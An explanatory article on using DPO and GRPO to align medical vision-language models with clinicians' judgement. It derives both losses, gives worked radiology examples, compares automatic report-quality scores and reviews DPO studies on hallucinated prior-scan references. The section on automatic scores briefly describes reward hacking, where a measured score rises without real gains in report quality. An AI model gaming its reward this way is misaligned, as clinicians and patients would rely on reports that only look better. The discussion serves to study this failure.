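# DPO and GRPO for aligning medical vision-language models with clinicians' judgement

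## How medical vision-language models are trained, and where DPO and GRPO come in

A medical vision-language model (VLM) takes a medical image and some text and produces text. The image may be a chest X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of skin or a microscope slide of tissue. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written. Many then train it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), two methods that use comparisons between answers instead of imitation. DPO uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same input, each answer receives a score, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods were first developed for text-only language models. Medical groups adopted them because a model that imitates reports fluently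 can still make statements that a clinician would reject.

Two tasks recur in the medical research. In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about an image, often by choosing among options. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray and the question of whether the heart appears normal in size. The right answer is no, and the reasoning behind it compares the heart with the chest, since a normal heart takes up less than half the chest's width. In report generation, the model writes the findings that a radiologist would otherwise dictate, which requires both recognizing what is in the image and using accurate clinical language (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, 2026). A VQA answer is easy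 to mark right or wrong, but a report may contain a dozen statements, some right and some wrong, and leave others out. Much of the difficulty in training models to write reports comes from reducing all this to one number.

In most current systems, an image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors, a small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. DPO and GRPO come after the other stages of training. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, went through those earlier stages in the usual order. Its developers continued training a general language model on medical text, adapted an image encoder to chest X-rays and their reports, trained the connecting network while holding the other two parts fixed, and finally fine-tuned the model on instructions for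 a range of tasks, including report writing (Hein, Chen et al., *CheXalign*, 2024).

### Supervised fine-tuning and what it copies

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers word by word. At each position in the example the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that the human author used. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the loss is

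$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with its adjustable weights $\theta$. In a guide written for radiologists, Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, put this kind of training among the task-specific methods and set DPO apart as an alignment-focused one.

Every token counts equally in that sum. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pleural effusion", meaning a little fluid around the left lung. If the model gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, the loss at that word is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. The loss at the first word is the same if the model is equally split between "There" and "A", even though only the side of the effusion matters to the patient. A model trained this way learns a radiology department's house style along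 with the findings, and a good part of the training signal goes into the style.

The reports also contain information that the model never receives. Much of the chest X-ray research uses *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a public collection of 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Each examination comes with the report that a radiologist dictated in routine care. While dictating, the radiologist had access to a summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier scans. Johnson and colleagues removed the clinical information that had been imported into the reports, and a model often gets only the current image. A phrase such as "the effusion has grown" then has no basis in the input, but SFT raises its probability like that of any other phrase. SFT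 also trains the model to copy the three underscores that replace each removed name or date.

SFT also doesn't show the model what to avoid. Hein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2024), who ran SFT on a dataset with good and bad answers and tracked the probability of both. The bad answers became more probable along with the good ones. This can happen because a report that puts the effusion on the wrong side shares nearly all its words with the correct report, so training that makes one more probable tends to do the same for the other. Preference methods add a training signal that pushes down the probability of the rejected answer.

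### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to those comparisons. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers earn high rewards. This requires running several large networks and sampling answers throughout training. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The paper showed that, under a standard assumption about how people choose, DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF.

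The derivation begins with the goal that RLHF already had. Write $x$ for the input (for a VLM, the image plus the question or instruction), $y$ for an answer and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. RLHF seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

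The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores mean little.

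This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they merge into a single average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the merged average turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself: the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. With $\beta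 = 1$ the same difference in reward gives a factor of only 1.1.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. The way out is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The assumption about human choice enters here. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model for paired comparisons, holds that the probability of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

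$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Both answers belong to the same input, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that the policy and the reference model can supply. Write $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for an answer's log-ratio, which is how far its log-probability under the policy lies above that under the reference model. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood to a collection of preference pairs then gives the DPO loss, which for one pair is

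$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. It needs no separate reward model, and it keeps the KL constraint implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

A single pair shows the mechanics. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and let the two answers be reports on one X-ray, the preferred report placing the effusion on the left and the rejected report on the right. Partway through training, the policy's log-probability for the preferred report is 2 above the reference model's, which makes that report about 7.4 times as probable as before. For the rejected report it is 1 below, or about 0.37 times as probable. The margin inside the loss is

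$$0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3.$$

Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$. Before training, when the policy and reference were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred report and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by $\beta$ times a weight of $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$. That weight was 0.5 at the start and shrinks further as the margin grows. If the policy had moved the wrong way, with the preferred report's log-probability 1 below the reference's and the rejected report's 2 above, the weight would be 0.57 and the loss 0.854. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly therefore get more weight in training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

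The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the log-ratio were −1 for the preferred report and −4 for the rejected one, the margin would again be 0.3 and the loss again 0.554, even though the preferred report would be less probable than before training. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will write the preferred answer more often. Some variants add an SFT-like term on the preferred answer to guard against this. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such variants, along with others that contrast a clean image with a corrupted one.

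Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, if seven of ten radiologists prefer one report, the loss over those ten votes is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and a larger margin fits them worse. If the dataset holds only one vote, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so one reader's close call counts the same as a unanimous preference. Having several clinicians judge the same pair is expensive, but without it the data can't show how contested a preference is.

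Rafailov and colleagues originally tested DPO on controlling the sentiment of text, on summarisation and on dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of these tests involved medicine or images. Applying DPO to a VLM only requires adding the image to $x$, but whether it brings the same benefit has to be tested.

### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics problems. GRPO modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because its predictions must be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. GRPO removes this network and uses the average score of several answers to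 the same question as the baseline.

One round of training starts with sampling. A snapshot of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ answers to each question. Shao and colleagues used 64 per question, while the example further down uses four. Each answer $o_i$ then gets a reward $r_i$, a single number from a rule, a metric, another model or a person. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

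$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. Shao and colleagues also tried process rewards, which score each step of the written reasoning. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the step containing it and all later steps. This variant did better in their experiments.

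The policy then moves so as to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. For each token, let $\rho$ be the probability under the updated policy divided by the probability under the snapshot. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the tokens of each answer and over the group, is

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

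Clipping limits how far one batch of samples can change the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and a token in a bad answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. Clipping matters only when developers make several updates on the same batch. Shao and colleagues made just one, so $\rho$ equalled 1 during that update and clipping had no effect.

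The KL penalty plays the same role as in the DPO derivation, but in GRPO it is an explicit term in the objective. Shao and colleagues estimate it for each token as $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$, which is zero when the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, that token adds 0.19 before multiplication by $\beta$, which they set at 0.04. Several later groups leave the penalty out to encourage exploration. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, do so for image questions with rewards of 0 or 1, and they also make the clipping asymmetric. Gulluk and Gevaert keep the penalty in their medical work.

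If the model samples four answers to the heart-size question and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that divides by three rather than four when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead.) Answers with the rarer outcome in a group always get an advantage of larger magnitude, so if three answers were right and one wrong, the right ones would get 0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73.

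If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *AgentMath* (2025) does. Every advantage is then zero, and the model gets no training signal from the group except whatever the KL penalty contributes. Such groups are common. A model that answers a certain kind of question correctly nine times in ten will produce four equal rewards in about 66 per cent of groups. A model that spots a subtle fracture one time in twenty will miss it in all four samples 81 per cent of the time, so the hard cases, where there is most to learn, mostly yield no signal. Larger groups make this less likely. Questions can also be filtered, and the variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only those with at least one right and one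 wrong answer among the samples.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between rewards, which matters when the reward is a report-quality score rather than simply right or wrong. Rewards of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference of 0.01 in an automatic score, which may well be noise, can therefore move the policy as strongly as the difference between a correct and an incorrect diagnosis.

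GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH set. Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the result of a majority vote among many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. They interpret this to mean that training made the model settle more reliably on answers it could already produce, and added little new ability. The finding concerns one model and two benchmarks, and they suspected that their simple sampling method was part of the cause. Still, it is consistent with how GRPO learns from a group of samples, because training cannot reinforce the mention of a fracture if no sample mentions it.

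### Fixed pairs, fresh samples and the clinician's time

A DPO dataset is finished before training starts. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes two answers per input, people mark the better one, and the policy trains on those fixed pairs. Clinicians can do the marking over weeks, and other groups can reuse the result. But the pairs capture only the SFT model's mistakes, and the policy may begin to make different ones as it changes. GRPO scores the policy's latest answers, so training can correct new errors as they appear. Shao and colleagues found some evidence that fresh samples help. They compared two versions of a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, one using samples from the SFT model and the other using samples from the current policy. The two versions performed about equally early in training, but the one using fresh samples was clearly better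 later. Because this experiment compared fresh and old samples within one method, it does not by itself establish that GRPO beats DPO.

Training on fresh samples requires more judgements than clinicians have time to make. Preference sets in recent VLM studies hold between 5,000 and 17,000 pairs, according to Kim and colleagues. At a minute per pair, 10,000 pairs would take one radiologist about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, which a hospital could conceivably arrange. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, which makes more than 9 million answers in one pass. Even a small medical run with 10,000 images and four reports per image would need 40,000 scores while training is paused, and no clinician will provide them. In GRPO, clinicians therefore have to contribute earlier, through an answer key, a reference report (the report a radiologist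 wrote for the scan) or a set of judgements from which someone builds an automatic scorer.

DPO and GRPO also use different forms of judgement. DPO needs only a label for which of two texts is better. Rafailov and colleagues note that, for language tasks generally, people often find this easier to judge than writing a good text themselves. The label doesn't measure how good the preferred text is, so both reports in a pair can miss a collapsed lung. GRPO uses a numerical score for each answer, which could in principle carry that information, but the algorithm discards most of it when it subtracts the group's mean. If four dangerous reports get slightly different scores, the best of them still gets a positive advantage.

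Preference pairs and scores can each be converted into the other. One can fit a reward model to clinicians' pairs and run GRPO on its scores, or score a batch of sampled answers with a metric and use the best and worst as a pair for DPO. A study that reports "DPO against GRPO" may therefore really be comparing two sources of judgement, so it helps to check the source before the algorithm. Shao and colleagues observe that all these algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, and they cite a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps in which about 20 per cent of the labels are wrong.

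GRPO optimises for clinicians' preferences only if the reward encodes them. As Gulluk and Gevaert note, the algorithm needs only one number per sample, and it trains the model to increase that number whatever it represents. In their experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model had a mean accuracy of 0.598 after SFT on six medical VQA datasets. GRPO with a reward only for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags left the mean almost unchanged, at 0.594. Adding a reward for an exact match with the correct answer raised it to 0.659, and adding a further reward for reasoning that resembled a stored example raised it to 0.689.

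The changes behind those averages varied by dataset. With the format reward alone, accuracy rose from 0.514 to 0.643 on the pathology set but fell from 0.510 to 0.410 on another, so something other than knowledge of the right answer was affecting the results. The comparison is also with the SFT model before GRPO. A stricter test would use a matched SFT control, a model given the same amount of further supervised training. Two other VLMs generated the example reasoning and a language model checked it, so no clinician's preference was used at any point. The experiment is good evidence that the content of the reward determines what improves, but it didn't test whether a doctor would find the explanations better.

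### Automatic scores that stand in for a radiologist

Generated reports can't be checked for an exact match, so researchers use automatic scores to compare them with the reference report. These scores measure the final result, but they often also supply the preference labels or rewards during training. This can lead to reward hacking, where the measured score rises without a rise in the quality it stands for. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, name the lack of standardised evaluation metrics as a significant challenge for the field. To illustrate how the main scores treat an error, suppose the reference reads "small left pleural effusion" and the generated report reads "small right pleural effusion".

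CheXbert F1 compares the findings in a generated report with those in the reference report. CheXbert (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a language model that labels chest X-ray reports for 14 observations, including pneumonia, fracture, pleural effusion and "no finding". It marks each one as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, except that "no finding" can only be positive or blank. Researchers run CheXbert on both reports and compute F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the generated report's findings that are also in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's findings that are also in the generated report). The wrong-side report gets a perfect score because both texts are positive for pleural effusion and the labels don't include location.

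On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert had an overall weighted F1 score of 0.798, compared with 0.805 for a radiologist. Its score varied by finding, with 0.928 for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and 0.664 for a lung lesion. Papers summarise the result in different ways. A micro-average pools all findings, so common ones dominate, while a macro-average gives each finding equal weight. Many papers, including *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, report scores for 14 findings and for the five most common. That study's team also built another labeller because CheXbert's performance varied on their own dataset.

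RadGraph-F1 compares reports in finer detail. A program called RadGraph turns each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities, such as "effusion" or "pleural", and whose edges are relations between them. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* defines the score as the average of two F1 values, one for matching nodes and one for matching edges. If RadGraph finds four entities in the example ("small", "left", "pleural", "effusion") and three relations, the wrong-side report matches three of the four entities and two of the three relations. Its score is the average of 0.75 and 0.67, or 0.71, which is high given that the error could lead a clinician to insert a needle into the wrong side of the chest.

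In practice, whole reports score far lower than that. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives a range of roughly 0.15 to 0.49 for current chest X-ray systems. It attributes part of the shortfall to RadGraph's extraction errors, which keep even a faithful report well below 1. This limit applies to correct reports that are worded differently from the reference, since a word-for-word copy would still score 1. A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 is therefore large for the field, but hard to translate into anything a clinician would notice.

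BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in overall meaning. It uses a language model to represent each word as a vector that depends on its context, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, and averages those similarities. "Left" and "right" occur in nearly identical contexts, so swapping them barely lowers the score. Mehmood and colleagues warn that surface-level language metrics can fail to detect findings that sound plausible but are absent from the image.

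Yu and colleagues developed RadCliQ after comparing automatic scores with radiologists' ratings, in work that *Faithful AI in Medicine* summarises. BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 tracked the ratings more closely than BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, or a label-based F1. Yu and colleagues then combined several scores, with weights fitted to the radiologists' judgements. *Faithful AI in Medicine* lists BLEU and RadGraph-F1 as the components, while Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, also list another word-overlap score and a CheXbert similarity. RadCliQ estimates the number of errors, so lower is better, though some papers report its inverse so that higher is better.

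GREEN, the score that Ostmeier and colleagues built, uses a language model as a judge. They had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports and trained a smaller open model on its verdicts. The judge counts the findings that match the reference and the errors of six types:

- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
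- a missing comparison

It also sorts errors into clinically significant and insignificant ones. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}},$$

or zero if nothing matches. A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.8. In the effusion example the judge should record a location error and no match, which gives zero. Of the five scores, GREEN is the only one whose definition singles out this mistake, provided the judge notices it. Location happens to be the error type on which the trained judge departed furthest from the six radiologists and from GPT-4.

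Ostmeier and colleagues compared the scores with six radiologists' error counts on a public set of 200 report pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. GREEN reached 0.63, RadCliQ 0.61 and BERTScore 0.49. The paper gives RadGraph-F1 as 0.57 in a table and 0.47 in the text. The 95 per cent intervals of GREEN and RadCliQ overlap almost entirely, so this test gives no reason to prefer either on accuracy, though GREEN has the advantage of listing the errors it finds.

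DPO needs preferences between reports, which error counts capture only indirectly. To test whether GREEN scores match such preferences, Ostmeier and colleagues showed two radiologists 100 chest X-rays, each with two generated reports, and asked which report they preferred and how confident they were. After cases in which the radiologists disagreed were dropped, the report with the higher GREEN score was the one they preferred 62 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval was 49 to 75, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-4, when asked directly which report was better, matched their choice in only 23 per cent of cases. The width of the intervals suggests that only about 50 to 55 pairs remained, which would mean the radiologists had disagreed on nearly half of the original 100. GREEN scores matched their choices more often on the pairs where they felt sure.

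## Using DPO to stop references to earlier scans that do not exist

Some errors can be spotted without comparing whole reports. If a model receives a single chest X-ray and writes "unchanged from prior", the comparison has no basis, whatever the X-ray shows. Such phrases can mislead a reader about the course of an illness. They also take the place of useful information, since "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to target only this error. They believed this was the first application of DPO to a medical VLM.

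### Why imitation produces the error

Radiologists routinely compare scans with earlier ones. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior", and found at least one in 76.3 per cent of the reports. This somewhat overestimates how many reports refer to earlier scans, because "change" can also describe a finding, as in "emphysematous changes".

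SFT trains the model to copy this habit. Suppose that after the words "heart size is", radiologists write "unchanged" in 60 per cent of reports on similar-looking images and something else in the rest. A model given only the current image can't tell the two groups apart. Its average loss at that word is $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to "unchanged", and this is lowest at $p = 0.6$. The loss therefore favours a model that makes comparisons about as often as radiologists do. If the model's most probable next word is always chosen, it would then write "unchanged" for all of these images.

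An experiment in *MAIRA-2* (2024), a paper on a report-writing model of the same name, fits this account. When the developers left earlier scans out of the training input, the model mentioned comparisons at close to the dataset's rate of 75 per cent.

The older remedy was to remove mentions of earlier scans from the training reports and retrain the model. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to delete these mentions, ran it over all of MIMIC-CXR, and retrained a system that assembles reports from existing sentences. The retrained system scored slightly higher against reference reports that a radiologist and two medical students had edited. DPO seemed likely to take less work, because it needs fewer edited reports and starts from a model that is already trained.

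### Preference pairs made by editing

Banerjee and colleagues took about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR training reports containing the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them. Radiologists helped to draw up a list of telltale keywords and examples for the prompt, but they did not vote on the pairs. GPT-4 labelled each sentence according to how much of it depended on an earlier scan. It left sentences labelled "none" alone and rewrote those labelled "partial", and the researchers dropped those labelled "all". The following pair is constructed to show the procedure (consolidation means that fluid or pus has filled part of the lung):

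| Original report (rejected) | Label | Edited report (preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart size is stable. | all | *(deleted)* |
| Consolidation at the left base has worsened. | partial | There is consolidation at the left base. |
| There is no pneumothorax. | none | There is no pneumothorax. |

The rejected report here is the radiologist's own, and it was presumably accurate, because the radiologist could see the earlier scan. It is rejected because a model without that scan shouldn't write it. The procedure can also lose information. GPT-4 worked from the text alone and couldn't tell whether the heart was of normal size, so it deleted the first sentence, and the preferred report doesn't mention the heart. Ramesh and colleagues had told their human editors to replace such a sentence with a description of the heart's current state.

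GPT-4 removed only about 60 per cent of the references to earlier scans in the training set, sometimes leaving a word like "increased" in a sentence it had otherwise cleaned. The released version of the data, *ReXPref-Prior* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), comes with a warning that GPT-4 occasionally introduced unrealistic wording or deleted too much.

### Giving the offending words more weight

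In standard DPO, the sentence about pneumothorax counts as much as the one about the heart. Banerjee and colleagues worried that this would penalise the model for correct sentences that happen to stand in a rejected report. They therefore replaced each report's log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted sum over its sentences $s_i$:

$$f(\pi, y, x) = \sum_i w_i \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}),$$

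where $w_i$ is 1 for a sentence that GPT-4 rewrote or marked for deletion, and $\gamma$ for any other. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives standard DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ halves the weight of the unaffected sentences, and $\gamma = 0$ ignores them.

This problem may be smaller than it looks. An unaffected sentence appears in both reports, and DPO adds its log-probability in the preferred report and subtracts it in the rejected one, so most of its effect should cancel. It doesn't cancel exactly, because the text before it differs between the reports.

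### What fell and what didn't rise

Banerjee and colleagues tested three DPO models on 1,383 MIMIC-CXR studies. They compared them with the model they started from and with an SFT control trained on the edited reports for the same number of steps. They counted references to earlier scans by searching for 43 word fragments. The accuracy scores below use the edited reference reports, and the last column comes from clinicians who read the outputs for 33 of the studies.

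| Model | Lines citing earlier scans, per report | Reports with at least one | RadGraph-F1 | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 52% | 0.192 | 1.38 | 64% |
| SFT control | 1.28 | 56% | 0.252 | 1.00 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 27% | 0.193 | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 21% | 0.176 | 1.36 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 25% | 0.195 | 1.32 | 70% |

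DPO cut the unwanted lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while the SFT control barely reduced them. The DPO models' accuracy scores stayed near the starting model's, which Banerjee and colleagues describe as maintaining clinical accuracy, but the SFT control scored much higher than all of them. They suggest that reports mentioning earlier scans describe harder cases, so extra training on them helps. The starting model may also have needed more training in general. Running SFT first and then DPO would have been the natural next experiment, but all three DPO models began from the starting model.

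The experiment by Banerjee and colleagues shows that SFT on reports edited by GPT-4 did not remove the error. It does not establish their broader conclusion that cleaner data alone cannot remove it and that the DPO loss is necessary. By the same 43-fragment count, the edited training reports still contained about 1.2 references each, close to the 1.28 per report that the SFT control wrote. The control may have failed because it reproduced the references GPT-4 had left in. DPO tolerates this kind of noise better, since even a half-cleaned report has fewer references than the original and the training signal comes from the difference.

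A radiologist or a radiology resident compared the five outputs for each study with the original report, seeing the outputs in random order and without knowing which model had written each one. By their count, lines referring to earlier scans fell from 0.97 per report to between 0.30 and 0.52, a reduction by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2, which is smaller than the reduction in the automatic count. The $\gamma = 0.5$ model removed the most references, but 28 of its 33 reports (85 per cent) had a major error, against 21 of 33 for the starting model. The sample is very small, and part of the difference may be chance, since there is no obvious reason for the middle setting to give the most extreme results. The difference is still a reason to distrust the $\gamma = 0.5$ model, which also had the worst RadGraph-F1. No DPO model had fewer major errors than the starting model, and around two-thirds of the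 reports from most of the models had one.

### An unusually easy target

References to earlier scans that do not exist suit DPO better than most errors in radiology reports. They are easy to describe and can be found without looking at the image. Editing them out of a report produces two versions that otherwise match, and a word search can measure whether training reduced them. The search agreed with the clinicians on 135 of 165 outputs, and most of its errors were overcounts. A word search could not find a missed fracture, because someone would have to look at the X-ray.

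For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about whether DPO makes a model better at reading images. A model can stop writing "unchanged" without reading the image any better. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of the image a model gave weight to as it wrote particular words. The model gave weight to the windpipe when writing "endotracheal", but spread it over the background and support devices when writing "unchanged" and "stable". These are only a few examples, but they fit the view that references to earlier scans come from learned language patterns.

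Later work has questioned whether suppressing these references is the right aim. Comparisons are useful when an earlier scan exists, and Li and colleagues object that a model retrained on reports without comparisons loses the ability to make valid ones. The objection also applies to the DPO pairs. Some of Banerjee and colleagues' prompts included the report's note of which earlier scan the radiologist had consulted, yet the training still penalised the comparison. Li and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal activations while it writes, and users can switch this off when they supply an earlier scan. The adjustment lowered a classifier's score for such references from 0.237 to 0.189 on one model. It had no effect on LLaVA-Med, which produced almost no such references to begin with.

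Supplying earlier scans during fine-tuning also reduces references to scans that do not exist. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter medical VLM with earlier studies and other clinical context in its input wherever these existed, then tested it without any of that context. Comparison words appeared in 10.7 per cent of its findings sections, against 22.9 per cent for a model fine-tuned without context. For the impression, the summary at the end of a report, the figures were 25.8 and 43.8 per cent. This was ordinary SFT, with no preference pairs, and the model could still compare scans when it had two. But about a quarter of impressions contained an unfounded comparison, leaving errors that preference training could correct.

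### Rejected reports that get the findings wrong

In *RRG-DPO*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, Liu, Wei and colleagues try to reduce both invented and missed findings, which is a harder target. The preferred report is again the radiologist's. To choose the rejected one, they use a biomedical text encoder to find the 20 training reports closest in meaning to the radiologist's report, then run CheXbert on all 20 and pick the one whose findings conflict most with the radiologist's.

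The Jaccard distance measures the conflict between two reports. It is one minus the fraction of all findings in either report that appear in both. If the true report lists an effusion and an enlarged heart, and a candidate lists an effusion and pneumonia, they share one finding out of three, so the distance is 2/3. Training the model to prefer the true report then teaches it to leave out the pneumonia and mention the enlarged heart.

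Much of a rejected report may still be true of the image. Liu and colleagues therefore build a third text, the "sub-preferred" report, by deleting from the rejected report the sentences whose CheXbert labels conflict with the true one. In the example this removes the pneumonia and keeps the effusion. With $h$ for the log-ratio between policy and reference model, as before, $y_s$ for the sub-preferred report and $[z]_+$ for $\max(0, z)$, the loss for one example is

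$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] - \lambda\,[-h(y_w)]_+ - \mu\,[-h(y_s)]_+\Big).$$

The second term, taken from an earlier variant called DPO-positive, applies when the true report becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The third does the same for the sub-preferred report. Liu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.3$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$. Plain DPO gives log-ratios of 2 and −1 the same loss as log-ratios of −1 and −4. With the added terms, if the sub-preferred report keeps its probability, the loss is 0.34 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, so making both reports less probable reduces the loss much less.

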